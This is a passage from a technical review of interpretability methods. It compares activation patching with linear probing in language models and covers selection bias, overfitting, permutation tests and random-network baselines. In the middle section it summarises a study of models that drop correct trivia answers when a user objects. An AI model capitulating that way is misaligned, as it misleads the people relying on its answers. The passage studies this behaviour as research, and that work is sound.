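Marks and Tegmark intervened only in the hidden states at the end of the statement, which they had chosen for their influence on the answer. For city statements, patching had already shown that some change to these states would move the answer towards TRUE, so a successful intervention there adds little evidence that the location matters.

Patching along the probe's direction adds evidence about that direction, because an influential location doesn't guarantee an influential direction. In Wong and colleagues' results, patching a whole hidden state sometimes worked when patching along the probe's direction did not.

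The intervention was not tested at other positions. Patching the hidden states over "The city of" has no effect, but adding a vector to them could still change the answer. If it did so as strongly as at the full stop, the intervention would no longer support the claim that the model stores truth at the end of the statement. This is a real possibility, because the truth directions had large effects for translations in the 70B model even though patching had not shown the end-of-statement pattern there.

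A better design includes a random sample of unselected states. The researcher trains a separate probe at each one, adds the probe's direction with the same scaling, and compares the effects with those in the selected states.

Wessel used random attention heads as a control of this kind, choosing them only from heads that had not passed the significance test and patching them at the same positions as the selected heads. Wessel credited the selected heads with an effect only if it exceeded both the effect of the random heads and the effect of a donor prompt with different words.

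Comparing selected with unselected states on the prompts used for selection would reintroduce double dipping. Vul and colleagues describe a study of jealousy in which activity in one brain region correlated with self-reported jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while activity in another region correlated at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had selected the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so these figures are not strong evidence of a sex difference. Vul and colleagues point out that completely random data could have produced the same pattern.

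A study can also avoid the selection altogether by testing every layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that adding a function vector works best at the same layers where patching restores accuracy. Some agreement was likely because both experiments use function vectors, but adding the vector could have worked best at other layers.

### What selection by patching does not bias

Some of brain-imaging researchers' defences of their methods also apply to patching. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), a reply to Vul and colleagues, argues that searching the whole brain for a correlation is a valid single-step method, and that plotting the selected voxels afterwards only describes the result. Likewise, a patching sweep is a complete experiment on which hidden states affect the answers to the prompts tested. The reasoning becomes circular when a researcher presents the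 size of the effect in the selected states as further confirmation.

*Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009) agrees that the published correlations were inflated, but attributes this mainly to the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. With few participants, only an overestimate is likely to pass a strict threshold. By the same reasoning, a patching study with few prompt pairs and a strict threshold will tend to overstate the effects it reports, even without a second analysis of the selected states.

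Patching also has an advantage over a sweep that picks the layer with the most accurate probe. The sweep can pick a layer whose probe did well on the test statements by chance, and the reported accuracy will then be too high. Patching selects a hidden state by its effect on the model's answer. If that state contained no information about truth, a probe trained on it would average 50% on new, balanced statements, however large the patching effect was. For the claim that truth is decodable at the selected state, patching therefore meets Kriegeskorte and colleagues' condition.

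Circularity doesn't undermine a claim limited to the selected states. If a probe accurately reads truth from the full stop at layer 15 on new statements, that finding is as sound as it would be if the researcher had picked layer 15 at random. But showing that truth is easier to read there than elsewhere requires probes at other states, and showing that the model stores truth only there requires interventions at those states as well.

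### Random networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs stricter statistics. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels with a significant response because it didn't correct for the number of voxels tested. The paper's counterpart to the salmon is a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods have still produced plausible explanations of what such networks compute.

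The paper proposes applying the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised copies of it, then calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The method doesn't require retraining the language model, so it can be practical even for large models.

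In one experiment, probes were trained to predict from BERT's hidden states whether a film review was positive or negative. At every layer they did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since a word's initial vector already reveals much of it. The comparison with random copies shows how much of a probe's accuracy depends on what the network has learned.

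This test suits the probing step well, because the researcher can train the same probe at the same token and layer in randomised copies of the model. The patching step is harder to test this way. A random network's output barely differs between the Toronto and Chicago prompts, but the recovered fraction hides this because it divides by that difference. Requiring correct answers to both prompts would exclude nearly all random networks. Even so, the group at the end of the statement gives evidence of what a model has learned, unlike the two corners of the grid where the fraction is always exactly 1.

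Comparing a trained network with random ones can't settle every dispute about how the trained one works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. Causal methods are especially prone to this when several mechanisms in a network are each sufficient for the same behaviour. In a patch-then-probe study, probes might read truth accurately along two different directions in one hidden state, and intervening on either direction might change the answer. Testing more prompts of the same kind would only give more precise estimates of both effects. To choose between the two explanations, a researcher needs an intervention for which they predict different results, such as the reversed answer code.

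The paper also asks researchers to report their uncertainty, the baselines they tested against and the alternatives that remain open. If they considered only a short list of candidates, they should say so, so that readers can treat the restriction as an assumption, not a finding. The states selected by patching are such a list. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. That exemption would cover a patching sweep that only suggests where to probe, but not the probe and the intervention that test the suggestion.

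## Overfitting: small samples and many candidate states

A patch-then-probe study can give misleading results even if it avoids circular reasoning, because it searches hundreds of hidden states with a limited number of prompts. When a hidden state has the largest patching effect or the most accurate probe, part of its lead over the others is usually due to chance.

### Few prompt pairs

Patching effects vary considerably from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of individual connections between components of GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half its mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they estimated the effects from gradients instead.

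Suppose a hidden state's recovered fraction averages 0.4 over all possible prompt pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over *n* pairs then has a standard error of 0.2/√n, or 0.09 for five pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, this hidden state passes about 13% of the time, and when it does, its measured average is about 0.54. If there are ten such states, one or two will typically pass on a given set of five pairs, and different ones may well pass on another set. With 50 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.03 and almost none of these states pass. But a hidden state whose true average is exactly 0.5 passes about half the time, however many pairs are used.

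Several studies have measured this instability by repeating the search on different prompts. They looked for circuits, the sets of connections between attention heads and MLPs that carry out a task, but they also chose the connections by patching effects. They define the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of their prompts (random samples of the original size, drawn with replacement) and searched for a circuit using each sample. The overlap averaged 0.561 over three small models and three tasks, a level at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections.

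New or paraphrased sets of prompts gave a higher overlap, about 0.8, which is odd because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new sample of the same size. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits using gradient estimates, so exact patching may be more stable. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

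Two searches can select different connections without finding different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a word from an earlier sequence. They grouped words into bands by frequency and searched for a circuit, or set of connections, three times per band, using newly sampled prompts each time. The average overlap between circuits from the same band ranged from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest. Yet circuits found on rare words generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Keeping only the connections that most of the repeated searches selected raised accuracy by about five points. Likewise, if one sample in a patch-then-probe study selects layer 14 and another selects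 layer 15 at the same full stop, the two results hardly disagree.

Changing the template can matter more than changing the words in it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Paraphrasing had much less effect in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, perhaps because they averaged over whole sets of prompts. A researcher who resamples prompts from one template may therefore keep selecting the same states, but would select different ones with another template.

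*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that exact patching takes a number of runs proportional to the prompts times the components. The full sweep needs to happen only once, so even if it uses few pairs to save runs, the selected states can be measured again on many more. Sweeping 320 hidden states over 20 pairs takes 6,400 runs, and measuring ten selected states again on 200 new pairs takes only 2,000 more. The second set of measurements avoids the overestimate caused by selection because the new pairs weren't used to choose the states.

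### The best of many probes

Suppose a researcher trains probes at 400 hidden states, none of which contains any information about truth, and tests each probe on 50 statements, half of them true. Each probe's number of correct answers then behaves like the number of heads in 50 coin tosses. It averages 25, with a standard deviation of √(50 × ½ × ½), or about 3.5. A single probe gets at least 35 right, a score of 70%, with a probability of only 0.33%. But if the 400 probes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

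1 − (1 − 0.0033)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73

More generally, the best of *m* uninformative probes, each tested on *n* statements, has an average score of about

½ + z / (2√n)

where *z* is the average value of the largest of *m* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 400 probes *z* is 2.97, so the best one scores about 0.5 + 2.97 × 0.071 = 0.71. The table gives the best score for other numbers of probes and test statements.

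| Probes compared | 50 test statements | 200 test statements | 1,000 test statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 40 | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| 400 | 71% | 60% | 55% |

If patching reduces 400 candidates to five without using the test statements, the advantage from luck falls from 21 points to 8. Choosing a single hidden state before probing removes this advantage entirely.

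Hidden states in a real model aren't independent, because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. If the scores of any two probes have correlation ρ, the best probe's advantage shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), from 21 points to 15 when ρ is 0.5 and to 7 when ρ is 0.9. However, correlated probes also do well or badly together. If probes at ten neighbouring layers all score 60% on the same 50 statements and their predictions are nearly identical, they amount to one result, not ten confirmations, and that result would occur by chance about one time in ten.

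One way to correct for the search without knowing ρ is to shuffle the labels, retrain every probe, record the best score, and repeat this many times. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the hidden states, so it preserves their correlations. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) uses this method in a study of models that abandon correct answers when a user objects. In the smallest model, the best of 336 attention heads had an AUROC of 0.742, the same as the 95th percentile of the best scores with shuffled labels. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the best of 784 heads scored 0.840, just above the 95th percentile of 0.821.

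### Selecting before cross-validation

Researchers who classify tumours by gene activity face the same problem, often with thousands of genes and fewer than 100 tissue samples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined claims that two or three genes were enough for an accurate diagnosis. One data set covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. The cross-validated error was 6.5% for a classifier using three genes chosen from all 62 samples. When they instead chose the genes again within each fold, without the held-out samples, the error was about 15% with eight or more genes.

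They then shuffled the tumour and normal labels 20 times, so that no gene could predict them except by chance. When genes were chosen outside the cross-validation, the average error was still close to zero for 128 genes and about 10% for eight. Choosing them inside the cross-validation gave an error of 40% to 45%, as expected with random labels. The errors were too low in the first case because the held-out samples had helped to select the genes, as in Kriegeskorte and colleagues' brain scans.

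*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a milder form of this error, in which researchers choose several gene sets using only the training samples, then keep the set that scores best on the validation samples. Training a probe at every layer and reporting the highest test score is the same mistake. Selecting states by patching is less prone to this bias, but the bias returns if the researcher probes all the selected states and reports only the best score.

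### More dimensions than statements

Marks and Tegmark's set of city statements provides about 1,200 for training, while each hidden state in the 13B model has 5,120 numbers. A linear probe can fit that many statements perfectly whatever their labels. Let *H* be a matrix with one hidden state in each of its 1,200 rows, and *y* the list of labels, written as 1 and −1. The weights *w* reproduce every label exactly if

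Hw = y

This is a set of 1,200 equations with 5,120 unknowns. As long as no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, it has a solution for any *y*, such as

w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y

A linear probe with weights w = (y₁, y₂, 0) fits any labels y₁ and y₂ for the hidden states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Even with about 10,000 statements, twice the number of dimensions, a linear probe could separate the two classes perfectly for about half of all possible labellings. Perfect accuracy on the training statements is therefore no evidence that the hidden states encode truth.

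The difference of means has no weights to fit, but its accuracy on its own training data can also be misleadingly high. Each statement pulls its class average slightly towards itself, and these small pulls add up over thousands of dimensions. If the hidden states varied equally in all directions, a difference of means computed from *n* randomly labelled statements in *d* dimensions would classify those same statements with an accuracy of about Φ(√(d/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 5,120 dimensions and 1,200 statements, that is 98%. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the actual accuracy would be lower.

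On new statements, a probe fitted to random labels falls back to 50%, so a wide hidden state doesn't invalidate a good score there. But new statements often contain familiar words, and a wide hidden state gives the probe plenty of room to memorise which label goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measures how much a probe can achieve this way. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar connects the words to these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They define selectivity as

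selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed ELMo, an older language model, with linear probes and with small neural networks.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
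| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The larger network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. Dropout, a popular way to limit overfitting, didn't reliably improve selectivity, but using a smaller network did. Layer 1 gave slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1's lead may come from word identity, which a probe can read more easily there.

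The last comparison also shows a weakness of control tasks. The same type of linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags in one layer and 65.2% in the other, so the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on random tags and would count as the least selective of those compared, although another of its tests suggested the opposite. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline and treat a low value as a sign that the probe may have relied on spurious features.

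For the city statements, a control task would give each city a random label and test the probe on other statements about the same cities. A high score would show that the probe can recognise the cities. Recognising cities can't help it detect truth if every city appears equally often in true and false statements, so balancing the data is as important as measuring selectivity.

### Hidden states from the same source

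A researcher can obtain thousands of hidden states from a few dozen texts, but they don't count as thousands of independent examples. If *N* hidden states come in groups of *m* from the same source, and the probe's errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 questions, 200 hidden states from each and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 hidden states are worth about 100. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is then 5 points, not half a point.

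The same dependence can also inflate the accuracy itself. Suppose all 200 hidden states from each question have the same label, and the researcher randomly assigns 80% of states to the training set and 20% to the test set. Nearly every test state then has about 160 others from the same question in the training set. A probe can score close to 100% by learning to identify each question and its label, without detecting the property.

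The remedy is to assign each source entirely to training or testing. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas split the questions into five folds because hidden states from one chain are strongly correlated. Wong and colleagues kept all four options of a multiple-choice question together in the final test and when they tuned the probe's penalty. The right grouping depends on the claim. To claim that a probe detects truth in any wording, researchers need to hold out whole templates, because holding out cities tests only whether the probe works for new cities.

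### A protocol

The following design deals with all of these problems.

1. **Split.** The researcher divides the sources into three groups, for locating, training and testing. Every prompt from one source goes into the same group.
2. **Locate.** In the first group, the researcher runs the patching sweep, resamples the prompt pairs many times, and keeps the hidden states that pass the threshold in most of the samples.
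3. **Train.** In the second group, the researcher fits the probe and makes every remaining choice by cross-validation, with folds grouped by source. These choices include the hidden state, if several are left, and the penalty, even if an intervention decides it.
4. **Test.** In the third group, the researcher measures the probe's accuracy and the effect of the intervention once, and resamples whole sources to obtain confidence intervals.

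When there are too few sources for three groups, the researcher can cross-validate the entire procedure, repeating the patching and training in each fold. Different folds may select different hidden states, just as Ambroise and McLachlan expected different folds to select mostly different genes. The resulting score then measures how well the procedure performs rather than how well any one hidden state does.

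A permutation test estimates how well the whole procedure would score if the labels were unrelated to the hidden states. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns every step that used them, records the final score, and repeats this many times. The p-value formula is the same as in the comparison with random networks, with shuffled runs in place of random copies, so 99 shuffles can give a value as low as 0.01. Shuffling the labels only for the final probe would not account for luck in choosing a hidden state and a penalty.

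Randomly exchanging the labels within a prompt pair, so that Chicago sometimes counts as the true statement, is a poor control for patching when hidden states are ranked by recovered fraction. The recovered fraction keeps its sign when the two prompts trade places, because its numerator and denominator both change sign, so the shuffled runs would select much the same hidden states as the real one. The researcher can instead rank hidden states by how far each patch moves the answer towards the label assigned to the donor, which averages out to about zero when the labels are random. Each shuffled run should keep as many hidden states as the real run did. If the original sweep patched in both directions, the shuffled runs can reuse its stored results.

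The shuffling also has to account for which examples share a source. If labels vary within a source, they can be shuffled within it, as Aamir and Bin Adil did within each question. If the labels from one source depend on each other, it is better to move them together. Jiang, who probed models at every step of a string, exchanged whole sequences of labels between strings. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

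### A significant direction that does nothing

Aamir and Bin Adil followed much of this protocol, and their results show why a low p-value is not enough. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models trivia questions, then objected to the answers in four ways, from simple doubt to an appeal to experts. They selected questions on which a model sometimes kept its correct answer and sometimes switched to a wrong one, and computed a direction from the difference in mean activations between the two outcomes. They scored each direction on questions not used to compute it, with a minimum AUROC of 0.70 set before they collected any data. In three models, they then deleted the direction at every layer and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer on held-out questions.

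| Model | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Wrong switches before deletion | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions scored above the threshold set by shuffled labels, but only the one in Qwen2.5-7B had a detectable effect, cutting wrong switches by about a quarter. That threshold tests only whether the hidden states carry some information about the outcome, and with enough questions even a very weak signal will exceed it.

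Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters to the model, but they base this on only three models. The interval for the 1.5B model includes −4.8, so its direction may have as large an effect as the 7B model's. The interval for Llama excludes an effect that large, but Llama belongs to another family and often produced repetitive text in the intervention software. Qwen2.5-14B, with an AUROC of 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed that run to stay within their budget.

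The study also found a confound that shuffling didn't remove. Each question received each type of objection once, so conversations about the same question that ended differently always contained different objections. A direction could therefore partly reflect the wording of the objection. Attention heads in the first layer have processed too little of the text to encode whether the model will give in, yet in Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of them beat their own shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the layers. Shuffling the outcomes within a question breaks their link with both the wording and the model's decision, so beating the threshold doesn't show which of the two a direction detects. Aamir and Bin Adil also computed a separate direction for each type of objection. All the directions they compared within a model had positive cosine similarities, which suggests that the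 directions share more than the wording.

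## Choosing hidden states by correlation instead

A researcher can skip patching and choose hidden states by how well a probe predicts the property from them. This approach, correlational localisation, usually takes less compute and needs no matched prompts. It often selects different hidden states than patching does. The difference matters a great deal if the aim is to explain the model, but much less if the aim is only to detect something in it.

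### Sweeps and similarity rankings

The most common form is a layer sweep. The researcher trains the same kind of probe at every layer and token position, scores each on held-out texts, and keeps the location that scores best. Wang and Veitch (2025, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*) replicated a well-known case in which researchers trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the 16 that best separated truthful from untruthful answers. A sweep over positions works only if each position plays the same role in every text. The fourth token may be a city in one statement and "of" in another, so most sweeps cover all the layers but only a few well-defined positions, such as the full stop in each statement.

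Researchers can also rank locations by similarity, preferring those where hidden states are closest together for texts that share the property, relative to texts that don't. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) use a simple similarity-based classifier, which averages the hidden states for each class and assigns a new hidden state to the class with the nearest average. Similarity measures compare whole vectors, so they can miss a property that takes up only a small part of a hidden state.

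Similarity has also predicted the effects of interventions poorly. When Cheng and Zhang swapped hidden states between pairs of tasks, the similarity of the two tasks' hidden states correlated only 0.31 with the swap's success. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested whether a function vector taken from one wording of a task would work on another wording. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between the two wordings' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in success.

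### The cost in forward passes

A probe sweep takes little compute because a single forward pass (one run of the model on one text) produces every hidden state for that text. LLaMA-13B computes 320 hidden states for the eight-token statement about Chicago. If a researcher has 1,500 statements of the same form, 1,200 for training and 300 for testing, then 1,500 forward passes produce the data for probes at all 320 locations. The hidden states take up about 4.9 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and fitting 320 linear probes takes much less compute than running the model.

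Patching needs a separate run for every hidden state in every prompt pair, plus two runs per pair to record the clean and corrupted results.

| Method | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Probe sweep, 1,500 statements | 1,500 |
| Patching sweep, 1 pair | 322 |
| Patching sweep, 20 pairs | 6,440 |
| Patching sweep, 100 pairs | 32,200 |

The researcher can reduce the computation needed for patching by skipping the tokens before "Chicago", which leaves 200 locations to patch. Each patched run also needs to recompute only the layers after the patch, about half of them on average. With both savings, patching 100 pairs takes about as much computation as 10,000 full runs. Attribution patching would need only 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes, but its estimates can be badly wrong.

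A patch-then-probe study also needs the 1,500 runs to train its probe. With 20 pairs and no shortcuts, it takes 7,940 forward passes in total, about five times as many as a probe sweep. With a single pair, as in each of Marks and Tegmark's published maps, it takes 1,822, about a fifth more than a probe sweep. The difference is much larger for long texts. An 80-layer model computes 80,000 hidden states for a 1,000-token conversation, so a full patching sweep takes 80,000 runs per pair, while a probe sweep still takes one run per conversation.

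The methods also need different data. Patching needs pairs of equal-length prompts with an answer to measure, while probing needs only labelled texts, but many more of them.

### Where the two methods disagree

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared patching with probing in a vision transformer, a model that treats small squares of an image as tokens. They trained a 12-layer model to count the black shapes in an image, from one to ten, and it made no errors on test images. The model computes its answer from an extra token called CLS, which gathers information from the whole image.

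In their main example, one image contains objects A and B and the other contains only A. In the early layers, copying the hidden state at B's position into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, copying the hidden state at A's position also changed the answer to 2, even though A looks the same in both images. By then, the hidden state at A's position must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

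But in those middle layers, probes on the object tokens recovered little about the count. They passed 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where patching the same tokens no longer affected the answer. For CLS, the probe passed 90% in the middle layers, but patching changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still updating CLS in the middle layers. If so, the other tokens, which still come from the corrupted image, can overwrite the patched count.

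The probe's task was harder than the patch's, though, because the probe had to predict the exact count out of ten, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. In another example, Huang and Chang copied the hidden state over a rectangle from a three-object image into an image with only the rectangle. The answer rose to 2 but never reached 3. The middle layers may therefore carry only a rough signal that there are more objects elsewhere, and a probe for exact counts would score poorly on such a signal. The probes were also trained on only 750 images, with hidden states of 768 numbers, so overfitting may have lowered the weaker scores.

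*Encoded Early, Used Late* found an even wider gap in Llama-3.3-70B. The model planned research projects with a partner who played a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor, and who never stated their level. Just before the model's next turn, a probe identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy at layer 8 of 80, compared with 25% for guessing. Probe accuracy was close to chance by layer 40. Adding the difference between two levels had a normalised effect of 0.01 at layer 8 but more than 0.90 from layer 40 onwards.

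Part of this pattern comes from measuring the effect with a probe at the last layer instead of with the model's answer. A change made close to that layer passes through less computation before it reaches the probe. The last-layer probe is also a doubtful measure because the property was hard to read anywhere in the second half of the model. But late patches also changed the model's predictions more, replacing about a third of its five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 replaced almost none. The study covers one model and 28 conversations.

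Jiang fine-tuned pretrained models to track how deeply brackets are nested, then trained a probe and deleted its direction at each layer. The best layer for reading nesting depth came several layers after the one where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. The table numbers the layers from 0, and the last column gives in brackets the standard deviation over four training runs.

| Model | Number of layers | Best probe layer | Probe accuracy | Layer with most damage | Accuracy lost, in points |
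|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 98.8% | 7 | 30.2 (19.0) |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 99.0% | 19 | 46.3 (19.9) |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 98.8% | 9 | 21.2 (23.0) |

At layer 23 of Mamba-130M, where the probe did best, deleting the probe's direction lowered the score by only 0.7 points. The drop varied widely between training runs, so the layer with the largest drop is uncertain. Each deletion removed only one direction, so the results don't show whether the model needs the property.

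Several layers often tie for the highest probe accuracy. On bracket nesting, each of Jiang's small four-layer designs reached 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so the choice among those layers was arbitrary. For the small Mamba model, the selected layer was layer 2 in some training runs and layer 3 in others. Deleting the direction removed 12% to 14% of the model's above-chance performance at layer 2 and none at layer 3. A researcher who averaged these results would conclude that the trained models differed, when only the choice of layer did. Jiang takes the earliest layer within half a point of the highest accuracy, which makes the choice consistent but doesn't make the chosen layer any more likely to be one the model relies on.

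These results rule out a simple correction such as always choosing a layer slightly before the one where the probe is most accurate. A probe can read a property well before it affects the output, as with the partner's expertise, or long after the model has stopped using it, as with the count over the objects in the final layers.

### When no single hidden state is enough

Cheng and Zhang found a case in which patching single hidden states would have failed too. They gave Llama-3.2-3B eight simple tasks, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it, with five examples of the task in each prompt. Their classifier identified the task from the hidden state at the last token of the examples, with 100% accuracy at early, middle and late layers. They then replaced that hidden state with its average from prompts for a different task. The model never switched to the other task, whichever of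 its 28 layers they patched.

The perfect score is unsurprising, because that token belongs to the last example's answer, and a word in capitals reveals the task. The model could also infer the task from four other examples. When Cheng and Zhang set the hidden state at layer 14 to zero, the model still answered every question correctly.

Replacing the hidden states over all the examples at once, at layer 8, worked much better for some tasks. In one test, the prompt showed examples of repeating a word, but with hidden states from the capitals task, the model wrote words in capitals in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing the hidden states only at the answers in the examples gave 94%, and replacing them only at the questions gave 0%. This was one of the best of the 56 pairs of tasks. The average was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%.

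The copied hidden states may have carried the format of the answer more than the task. Adding a full stop to each answer in the capitals task reduced transfer between the two versions to 0%. In a smaller test on the capitals and repetition tasks, shuffling the copied hidden states among the positions lowered the success rate from 95% to 55%, so their exact order mattered only in part. Cheng and Zhang also counted only complete switches from one task to the other, so their measure would miss any smaller effects that a single patch might have had on the model's probabilities.

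A researcher using a probe sweep would have confidently chosen the last token of the examples. A patching sweep over single hidden states would have given no reason to choose any there, but that result is more useful because it would lead the researcher to try patching hidden states in groups.

### Steering without readable answers

*Steerable but Not Decodable* counted how often function vectors work where the logit lens fails. It tested 12 tasks on each of six models, 72 cases in all, and treated accuracy above 10% as success for both steering and reading. In 10 cases, adding a function vector made the model do the task, but the logit lens couldn't find the right answer at any layer. In only three cases did the logit lens succeed where the function vector failed.

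Some of these failures came from the logit lens itself, since a small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in five of the 10 cases. No method tried could read it in the other five. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the answer became readable only at layers 28 to 32. This gap is less surprising given that a function vector carries the task, while the logit lens is used to read out the answer.

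A property can also be readable in two parts of a model but matter in only one. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which use separate pathways to understand and generate images. For each pathway, they computed the direction that separates text from images, then weakened it while the model worked on text-only problems. In BAGEL's generation pathway, this lowered accuracy on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on logic problems. Spatial information was also decodable in the understanding pathway, but removing directions there damaged performance in general. Probes alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer one pathway to the other.

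### Where the two methods agree

Probing and patching agreed most clearly in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, the study of models trained to track shuffled objects, where they always identified the same strategy. Before the experiments, the researchers worked out what both methods should find for each of several strategies a model might use. In one strategy, the first layer combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the next combines pairs into groups of four, and so on.

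Suppose there are eight shuffles. By the end of layer 1, the model has computed the order of the objects after each of the first two shuffles. By the end of layer 2 it has done so for the first four, and by the end of layer 3 for all eight. A probe should therefore succeed at the first 2, 4 and 8 positions after layers 1, 2 and 3. If the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the first shuffle, then after layer 1 that shuffle affects the final answer through the hidden state at position 2, so the researcher has to restore the first two positions. After layers 2 and 3, the researcher has to restore the first four and all eight, so patching should show the same doubling as probing.

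The models' results roughly followed either this pattern or that of a second strategy, in which the model first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. A probe could read odd or even from early layers in models with the second strategy, but only at the final layer or not at all in models with the first. The agreement concerns how the computation unfolds, not which single hidden state matters most. The main patching experiments replaced every hidden state up to a given position, so copies of the same information at several positions could not hide an effect.

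The agreement is looser in *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a study of gendered phrasing. Van Koevering and Field used GPT-4 to write two versions of each request for a workplace document, such as an email or a job application. One version had features that earlier research associates with women's writing, such as "maybe" and "I think", and the other was more direct. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe distinguished the two versions best at layer 5, with 98.8% accuracy. Patching from one version to the other changed the model's predictions most in layers 0 to 7. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the probe found representations the model uses.

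But both curves are nearly flat. The probe stayed above 96% from layer 1 to the end of the model, and patching at layer 22 still had 83% of the largest effect, so almost any layer would have seemed to confirm the result. The patching measure also counted any change in the predictions, so it can't separate the effect of phrasing from general disruption.

The same study also has an example of disagreement. When the request included a name to sign off with, a probe could predict whether the name was typically male or female, again best at layer 5, with 71.7% accuracy. Yet the names had almost no effect on the responses. (The responses came from GPT-4 and the hidden states from Llama, so the comparison is indirect.)

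### What might separate the two groups

One likely factor is how early a probe can read the property. If the property is obvious from the words in the prompt, a probe can succeed in almost every layer, and its accuracy is weak evidence of where the model uses the information. In the shuffling task, the probe can't succeed until the model has worked out the order of the objects, so a rise in accuracy shows where the computation happens.

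Whether the two methods agree also depends on where the model produces its output. The shuffling models had to report the current order at every position, so that information was useful wherever a probe could read it. The counting model produced its answer only from CLS, so by the final layers the count in the hidden states over the objects could no longer affect the answer. All of these models were trained specifically for their tasks, so such training alone doesn't make the two methods agree.

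The size of the patch is another candidate. Patching a single position can fail because other positions hold the same information, as in Cheng and Zhang's experiment. Patching a whole prefix avoids this problem. It also matters whether researchers compare the whole pattern across layers or only the best layer, since small differences can change which layer ranks highest.

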